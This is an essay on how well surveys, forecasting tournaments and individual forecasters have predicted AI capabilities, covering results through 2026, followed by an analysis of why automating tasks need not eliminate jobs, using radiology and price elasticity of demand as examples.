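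Suppose every doubted task has the same unknown chance, p, of falling to a machine. Before seeing any evidence, treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Then, after s of n tasks have fallen, the chance that the next one falls is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The formula adds one success and one failure to those observed, so eight successes in eight trials give 9/10. Averaging p over its possible values gives the same result if each value is weighted by p⁸, the probability of eight successes in a row at that value. The average is then 1/10 divided by 1/9, or 9/10.

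A 9/10 chance that AI will do the next task is a much weaker claim than the pessimist's conclusion that AI will do every remaining task. Under the same assumptions, the chance that AI will do all of the next k tasks is 9/(9 + k), which is one half for nine tasks and 9 percent for 91. Anyone who accepts Laplace's rule should therefore expect AI to fail on at least one task if the list is long.

But the 9/10 figure is not reliable, because a claim of "never" can be proved wrong but not right. All the settled claims have therefore failed, and this would be true even if machines were about to stop improving. Brooks's dated forecasts are much better evidence because a claim about 2028 can turn out to be true or false.

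The table also includes only failed predictions, because I picked tasks that machines had gone on to do. Levy and Murnane's example of a left turn became famous after Waymo made it look wrong, but few people mention another example from the same paper, inserting a stent, which doctors still do. Suppose I add that task and three others: helping an old person out of bed, delivering a parcel inside a front door, and getting around an ordinary cluttered home with stairs. Machines have then done eight of the 12 tasks, and Laplace's rule gives 9/14, or 64 percent. The result depends on which tasks are included, and another researcher could add different ones and get 40 percent or 80.

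Laplace's rule also assumes that the next task resembles the earlier ones. Turing's point about biased samples applies here, because machines tend to reach some kinds of task first. A game of Go ends with a winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from each result. A computer can also check a formal proof. But a robot can't practise lifting frail people by trial and error, because its failures could injure them. Tasks that are easy to score are easy to train on, and everybody can agree when a machine has succeeded at them, so they dominate any list of tasks that machines have learned to do.

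Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory was very weak evidence about translation. Today's language models write briefs, translate and prove theorems with much the same method, so success at one task is now better evidence about the next. A figure of 9/10 may well be too low for work that people do entirely on a computer, and it is probably too high for physical care. Averaging the two hides the difference that matters most to someone choosing between accountancy and nursing.

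Laplace's rule also doesn't estimate when a machine will do a task. Half of the waits in the table were longer than 18 years. Although Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers could do, someone who believed him and became a translator at 25 in 1965 could have retired at 65, more than a decade before Google's translation service switched to neural networks.

Machines seem to have overcome recent doubts much sooner. Vitor's doubt lasted three years, and Klowden and Tao's doubt about deep conjectures lasted about six months. AI progress has certainly sped up, but these examples exaggerate how much, because the table includes only doubts that machines have already overcome. A doubt from 2022 can appear only if a machine overcame it within four years, and any that take 20 years can't be added until 2042.

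## How surveys and tournaments have judged AI progress

Brooks made his dated forecasts alone and scores them himself. A forecasting tournament does the same for a group. The organisers write the questions before anyone knows the answers, each participant gives probabilities, and the organisers later score every answer. Anyone who retells Hofstadter's prediction about chess has picked a famous failure, but a tournament's record includes the accurate forecasts as well as the wrong ones.

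The organisers still decide what to ask. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that experts word tournament questions to be unambiguous and measurable, while real situations are messier. Tournaments about AI include many questions about benchmark scores because these are easy to measure.

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

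This rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the average score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

That is smallest when p equals q, so neither exaggerating nor hedging helps.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes two components of the score. Calibration means that the events someone calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In a city where it rains on a third of days, a forecaster who gives a one-in-three chance of rain every morning has perfect calibration but no resolution.

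A single bad miss is weak evidence of bias, since events given a 9 percent chance should happen 9 percent of the time. Repeated misses in the same direction are better evidence.

### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", a name that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and collaborators first gave to the most accurate 2 percent of people in an earlier geopolitical forecasting tournament. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

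The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to the results AI later achieved.

| Result that AI reached | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams, up to postgraduate level) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
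| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results in the table are closer to one large surprise than to four, because language models produced all of them and anyone who underestimated how fast such models would improve was likely to be wrong four times. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, but this would be valid only if the results were independent.

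On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3 percent gives a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6 percent gives 0.84. The difference is small given that the experts thought the result nearly four times as likely. The log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster assigned to what happened. It separates the two groups more sharply, and it gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who assigned 0 percent to something that then happened.

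The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the real cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. The superforecasters were closer than the experts on both climate questions and further off on AI, as one would expect if they were cautious about all new technology.

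Over the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot, but it still did not beat the trend algorithm. Many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, which suits such algorithms.

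An earlier exercise had a similar result. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks for each of the next four summers. He recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* that the first year's scores were far into the upper tail of the forecasters' predictions. He and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress, so he decided to register forecasts of his own.

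### Benchmarks and everything else

The Metaculus AI tournament is useful because it also included questions unrelated to benchmarks. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned it in 2019 from the forecasting site Metaculus. It had 111 questions and offered prize money. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked for bias in the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

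Prieto checked where each true value fell within the range that the crowd had predicted. If the crowd is unbiased, the truth should fall below its 10th percentile a tenth of the time, below its median half the time, and so on. This held for all the questions combined, but the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of AI papers. Its forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, though the difference could be due to chance.

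When the crowd was too optimistic, it was often very wrong. The true value fell below the 10th percentile of its forecast more often than between the 10th and 50th, whereas with a good forecast it would fall between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th. The crowd also only narrowly beat chance, with an average log score of 0.7. Spreading probability evenly over the allowed range scores 0, and the average for all the site's questions with numerical answers was 2.17.

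Prieto doubts that these questions can support the conclusion that AI does surprisingly well on tests and disappoints everywhere else. The supercomputer ranking used in the questions mostly covers machines that run numerical simulations, and the number of papers that appear in six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

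The more recent AI Digest survey for 2025 collected forecasts from 421 people around the turn of the year. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
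| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were much more accurate than in 2022. Two were almost exact and one was too high. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3 percent, but a later correction doubled the error to about 13 points. On Cybench the forecasters were 20 points too low. Based on the reasons some of them gave, Epoch AI suspects that they neglected the existing trend and expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

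Most of the forecasters also had the advantage of answering after much of the year's increase had already happened. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 participants on its leaderboard answered after that announcement.

The AI Digest recruited its survey respondents mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI thinks they were probably more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world. Even so, four of their five median forecasts were too low, two of them only slightly.

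Some forecasts of AI progress have been too fast. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems taking over AI research and then improving very quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group found that progress on the scenario's numerical measures in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as predicted.

### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace and colleagues have run the best-known surveys of AI researchers, questioning people who publish at the main AI conferences. In 2016 the median respondent expected machines to translate languages as well as an untrained bilingual person by 2024, write high-school essays by 2026, drive trucks by 2027, work in shops by 2031, write a bestselling book by 2049 and work as surgeons by 2053.

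Machine translation arrived roughly when forecast. ChatGPT was writing passable school essays at the end of 2022, more than three years earlier than forecast. The company Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, though driving one motorway route is far less than a truck driver does. Nobody has yet automated the work of a shop assistant or a surgeon. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a website that takes payments, fine-tune a language model without help, and compose a song that sounds just like a new one by a popular musician. Coding agents can now do the first two. The song is harder to judge because listeners may disagree.

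The surveys' forecasts for AI as a whole are much less stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by its human authors, compares the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between the two, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", when machines can do every task better than people, moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

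The 69-year gap between those two dates is hard to explain. Sarma and colleagues attribute it to the time firms need to adopt the technology, but Grace and colleagues had told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Because occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Respondents seem to have answered nearly the same question differently depending on whether they pictured tasks or jobs. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question without changing the definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. A headline such as "experts expect AGI in 2047" is therefore weak evidence for that date, although it shows that most researchers did not expect AGI soon.

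### The expert panel since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys more than 330 specialists, 60 superforecasters and members of the public. Some of its forecasts are already out of date.

In the fourth round, in November and December 2025, the panel predicted the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent within a few weeks of the survey closing, matching the forecast for 2030.

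A reader objected that the set had only 15 problems. The four leading models had solved one each, three different problems in total, and GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which no model had solved before. On 15 problems, luck alone could easily shift a score by 12 points. These are good reasons not to read much into the size of the jump. But the forecast was about the best single model, and under the institute's rules the answer can no longer be below 33 percent.

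In the eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists predicted the longest time horizon, at 80 percent success, that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos, already above the public's median forecast for December and close to the other two.

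A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. METR had published that long-run rate in 2025, but it also noted that progress had recently been faster, doubling about every four months. At that faster rate, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours. The panel may well have extrapolated the long-run trend after it had already changed.

Other forecasts in the eighth round were cautious. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the most likely midpoint if they do. AGI here meant outperforming a strong professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This milestone leaves out physical work, so it should be easier to reach than the one Grace and colleagues asked about, yet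 the date is three years later than theirs.

Results that depend on a panel's agreement need careful reading. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising its launch report, where it had confused predictions of how the panel would answer with predictions of what would happen.

### How a solved problem can count as unsolved

Events have overtaken the panel's forecasts about mathematics more than its other forecasts. In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median estimates of 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. About a year later OpenAI released its solution of the Navier–Stokes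 problem, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

Some of the experts who gave low numbers wrote that these problems needed new concepts that current AI could not invent, and one wrote that current systems could not do this sort of creative mathematics at all. Others quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was a year or a year and a half from solving one of them. Later press reports identified it as Navier–Stokes. A different company solved that problem close to the date he had predicted.

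Yet many of the low forecasts will score well. The question counts as "yes" only if the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, explains that he found this rule and cut his estimate for 2027 to 2 percent. His Brier score for that date will be almost perfect. Someone who foresaw exactly what OpenAI would do in September 2026, but said 90 percent without checking the rules, will score a much worse 0.81.

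Mayland gave a 40 percent probability for 2030, twice the panel's median. That forecast is still unresolved and now depends on a committee. The only Millennium Prize awarded so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after publication. A similar delay would last until about 2033.

Other questions on the subject have the same difficulty. In November 2025, 230 Metaculus forecasters gave a 38 percent chance of yes to *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish its proof. In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, the median answer from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

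In the panel's ninth round, experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026, and two days later the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

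### Ten forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, came third in the 2025 AI Digest survey. In mid-January 2026 she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80 percent chance of completing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance for each harder one. She scored these forecasts early, on 13 August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

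AI could clearly do two of the easier tasks. Fable had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, and several systems had achieved perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, including on its hardest problem. AI could probably do a third, making a simple choose-your-own-adventure game from a one-paragraph prompt, and seemed close to making a coherent four-minute video. Fable's first assessment was that AI had managed the video too, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, she got simpler scenes such as fish swimming around. She was unsure whether AI could organise a child's birthday party.

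AI had arguably done only one of the five harder tasks, writing a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI agents had by then answered more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't quite settle whether AI has done this task, because Claude did not work alone and, as Williams reports, Alpöge published no ordinary paper in English. Of the other four tasks, AI was furthest from organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra wrote that she would certainly have heard of the first wedding organised by AI.

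If her probabilities were right, AI should complete five of the ten tasks by 31 December, four easier ones and one harder one. By mid-August, with about 60 percent of the time gone, it had completed about four. That suggests a pace 30 percent faster than she expected, at the low end of her estimate of 30 to 50 percent. With only ten tasks, though, judging one of them differently would erase the difference.

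Cotra cautions that she picked tasks that were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI. But she adds that when she made her forecasts, people whose views she respects told her the forecasts were probably too bullish.

### Whether the bias has shrunk

In the 2022 tournament, almost all forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks, and superforecasters underestimated it most. The AI Digest forecasters were much more accurate in 2025, but they were a different, more enthusiastic group and were forecasting one year ahead instead of three. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from learning.

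The expert panel is a better comparison, since it contains similar kinds of people. Its forecasts still underestimated progress on programming in the winter of 2025–26 and on task length in the spring. Superforecasters have changed their views more than the experts. In 2022 they gave lower probabilities than the experts to all four AI results, but by spring 2026 they expected models to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert expected. Over nine months they also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did.

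Revisions to forecasts can reveal a bias. Forecasters who can predict that they will expect faster progress next year should revise their forecasts now. A single large revision may only reflect news, such as the release of ChatGPT between Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys. But a group that keeps revising in the same direction has probably been reacting too slowly.

Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too bullish about benchmarks in 2025. A few weeks into 2026, she found her new forecasts for software much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). An unbiased forecaster would miss in both directions, but two years are too few to tell whether she is one. People who follow AI closely seem to have lost most of the bias in forecasts about a year ahead, and broader groups of experts have lost less of it.

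The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that several AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters at forecasting itself, as measured by a benchmark of real forecasting questions. One of them was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment, which certifies superforecasters and so has an interest in the matter, had argued in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the best approach is to combine superforecasters with AI.

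### From a benchmark to the economy

The AI Digest forecasters did worse on questions about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents assumed that revenue would at most triple, which would give only $19.2 billion even from that higher base. The forecasters also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

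If a group has underestimated test scores, that is weak evidence that it has also underestimated sales, and weaker evidence about wages. Metaculus forecasters in the earlier tournament were too low on benchmarks and slightly too high on economic indicators. In 2025, Cotra's forecasts were too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

Epoch AI describes the tasks in RE-Bench as "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. A system can therefore beat human experts on RE-Bench without being able to take over their jobs. Sarma and colleagues also report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, after which even a perfect forecast of the score gives no information about further progress.

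Accurate benchmark forecasts also don't show whose view of the future is right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 did about as well as people who expected this later. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the long-term risks.

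Forecasting how widely AI will be used takes different knowledge from forecasting what it will be able to do. Cars could already drive themselves when the panel predicted what share of American ride-hailing trips would be driverless in 2027, but the share at the end of 2024 was only 0.27 percent. The median expert forecast 7.3 percent. Mayland forecast 2.2 percent, because he assumed that the number of driverless trips would roughly double each year and that companies would have to win over regulators one city at a time. He compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, meaning that they grow faster than people put them to use.

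## From automated tasks to lost jobs

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. According to Inside Story, Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would outperform radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten years, which have now also passed.

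American hospitals still struggle to fill radiology posts. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the country has about 10 percent more radiologists than ten years ago, with 4,333 openings, and that their average pay rose 9 percent to $571,000 in 2025. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a lower 2025 average of $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly 36 percent over the same decade, so the real gain was about 9 percent.

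Radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. According to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. Jones (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians, the people who operate the scanners. Hinton's forecast did not cover technicians, but they get more work when doctors order more scans.

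Hinton was partly right about the technology. By 2017 a model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and companies now sell software that beats radiologists on benchmarks for hundreds of diseases. He has since said that he was talking only about analysing images. But his career advice was wrong, because a medical student who took it in 2016 gave up one of the best-paid specialties in American medicine.

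### Three other forecasts

The best-known estimate in this debate comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put 47 percent of US employment at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on nine measures such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave accountants a 94 percent chance of automation. It gave physicians and surgeons less than 1 percent, which conflicts sharply with Hinton's view.

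Frey and Osborne estimated what computers could do and said they were not predicting how many jobs would disappear. Newspapers often reported their 47 percent figure as a forecast of job losses. The US has added more than 20 million jobs since 2013 and employs more accountants than it did then, which refutes the forecast but not Frey and Osborne's estimate.

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. This forecast is hard to score because he said "could", so it would not be strictly false if neither happened. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most of the tasks done by people who work at a computer, such as lawyers and accountants,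 within 12 to 18 months.

| Forecast | What it predicted | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Computers could do 47% of US jobs | About 2023 to 2033 | Later deadline not yet due |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning outperforms radiologists, so stop training them | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Right about many kinds of scan, wrong about the need for radiologists |
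| Amodei, 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | 2030 at the latest | Not yet due |
| Suleyman, 2026 | AI does most office tasks | February to August 2027 | Not yet due |

Suleyman's forecast is about tasks, so it could come true next year even if Amodei's forecast about jobs turns out to be false. Several things have to happen between a machine doing a task and an employer cutting the job.

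### Why a job can outlast its tasks

AI may do only some of the tasks in a job. *Beyond Job Displacement*, by Autor and Thompson, gives the example of radiologists, who talk to patients, advise other doctors and manage staff as well as interpreting images. Radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images, according to a 2012 study cited by Works in Progress. If software took over all of that work and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many patients (1/0.64). Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if the amount of imaging grew by less than 56 percent. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per 1,000 insured Americans grew by 60 percent.

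A reader of the article objected that a typical radiologist spends more than 36 percent of their time reading scans. The 36 percent average includes teaching and surgical procedures, which many radiologists don't do, and counts meals as working time. If reading scans takes 60 percent of the time, the argument still works, but imaging would have to grow much more, by 150 percent, to keep everyone employed.

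In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides software engineering into three layers. Engineers decide what to build, execute it by writing and debugging code, and deliver it, which includes testing it, connecting it to customers' systems and taking responsibility for its faults. He estimates that execution was only about a third of the work. Suppose a project used to take 30 hours, ten of them coding. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the project takes 21 hours. Even if coding took no time, the project would take 20.

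The tasks that AI has not speeded up then limit how much anyone can finish. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. A growing backlog probably means more work for the laboratory technicians who run the tests. These are people's own impressions, though, and a longer list of hypotheses may include many bad ones.

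Completing a whole project is also harder than completing a single task. If an AI system succeeds at 95 percent of steps and a project has 20 steps, all of which must be right, it will finish about 36 percent of projects. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as designing a product, producing an animation or building a game. Human judges compared the results with the freelancers' work and found the best agent's work acceptable on 2.5 percent of the projects. Around the same time, the best model on GDPval matched or beat professionals on nearly half of the test's separate, clearly specified tasks.

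Models have improved a lot since then, so the 2.5 percent figure is a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. But the comparison shows that a high score on tasks can coexist with near-total failure on projects. It also suggests that the shift from failing most projects to finishing most of them may be abrupt. If a project has 20 steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate per step from 95 to 99 percent raises the share of finished projects from 36 to 82 percent.

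### Checking the machine's work

Someone usually has to check what the AI produces. Suppose an accountant needs 60 minutes to write a report by hand. An AI drafts it instantly, she needs 20 minutes to check the draft, and 30 percent of drafts are so bad that she starts again by hand. Her average time is 20 + 0.3 × 60, or 38 minutes. The AI produces a usable draft for 70 percent of reports, but it saves her only 37 percent of her time.

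If she knew in advance which reports the AI would get right, she could skip the checking and write only the other 30 percent, at an average of 18 minutes. Narayanan makes this distinction to explain why benchmark scores mislead. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed on the same 70 percent of tasks, or it might fail on any task. Companies can hand over work only to the first kind. His team measured models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

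In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to investigate every finding to work out which are false. Issue Number One (2026) quotes another radiologist, Moriarity, who makes more decisions each day because of AI. It also cites a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of radiologists viewed AI tools positively but only 46 percent said the tools' accuracy met expectations.

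Human checking doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Works in Progress describes a 2004 experiment in which specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68 percent. Many of those using prompts seemed to take the absence of one as a sign that the film was clean. This is an argument for having either the software or the specialist read the films alone, depending on whether the software is good enough.

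Regulators and insurers have mostly kept humans involved in diagnosis. American regulators demand much stronger evidence for software that reads scans on its own than for software that assists a doctor. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, and one insurer calls its clause the "Absolute AI Exclusion". These rules may change, but not just because the models improve.

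Companies also take time to reorganise. Factory owners at first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and changed nothing else, which brought little benefit. According to Narayanan, they took 40 years to work out that electricity let them arrange the whole factory around an assembly line, and he expects a similar delay with AI. The change can be much faster where mistakes have minor consequences and the work is already digital. Works in Progress reports that machines make 94 percent of content moderation decisions on Facebook and 98 percent on Instagram.

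### Ninety percent and a hundred percent

Automation can even create jobs, because people often buy more of something when it gets cheaper or faster. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, the median wait for an X-ray report on patients leaving emergency departments fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors began ordering scans they would not have ordered before. Neiman Health Policy Institute's *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (2026) finds that imaging use and radiologists' workloads are still rising.

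Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, e. If e is 1, customers spend the same total amount whatever the price, so halving the price doubles the number of sales. If e is above 1, customers spend more in total when the price falls, and if it is below 1, they spend less.

Suppose a job requires 10 hours of human work for each unit of output, and AI takes over 9 of them. If the price falls tenfold as well, customers buy 10^e times as much. Each unit now needs a tenth of the human hours, so total employment is multiplied by

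10^e × 1/10 = 10^(e−1).

If AI takes over a share a of the hours in an occupation and the price falls in proportion, employment is multiplied by (1 − a)^(1−e), where e is the price elasticity of demand, expressed as a positive number. When a is 0.9, employment falls to 0.32 of its original level if e is 0.5, stays the same if e is 1, and doubles if e is 1.3. The same automation can therefore eliminate two-thirds of the jobs in one occupation and double them in another where demand responds more strongly to price.

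| Share of hours automated | Employment if e = 0.5 | Employment if e = 1 | Employment if e = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row does not depend on e, because once AI does the final hour as well, no unit needs human work, however many units customers buy. In the right-hand column, employment quadruples as AI takes over 99 percent of the work, then falls to zero.

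An economist who watched that occupation for years would see jobs multiply as the machines improved, and might conclude that automation is good for it. That would be true until the machines could do all of the work. We therefore can't use the growth in radiologists' numbers since 2016 to predict what will happen if software learns to do the whole job, because jobs in the right-hand column grow up to that moment. In the left-hand column, the opposite mistake is to assume that an occupation losing jobs will soon disappear. One that has lost two-thirds of its workers may keep the remaining third for decades if nobody can automate the last tenth of the work.

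The last tenth of the tasks may well take longest to automate, since it tends to contain whatever is hardest for machines or reserved for people by law. "Zero" also refers only to jobs in this occupation. Its former workers can do other jobs unless AI can do those too, which raises a separate question about wages.

The calculation assumes that prices fall in proportion to the hours saved and that demand keeps responding to price in the same way. Prices may fall by less, because AI costs money to run and firms may keep some of the savings as profit. Demand can also become less responsive as a product gets cheaper. The economist James Bessen found that machines took over 98 percent of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of American weavers grew, because most people had owned very few clothes and bought much more cloth as its price fell. Once people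 had plenty, further price cuts raised sales little, and textile employment fell. An elasticity from a technology's early years may therefore be too high for later ones.

### What payroll records show

The largest American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and divides them into five groups.

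The sample shows no sign of mass displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent.

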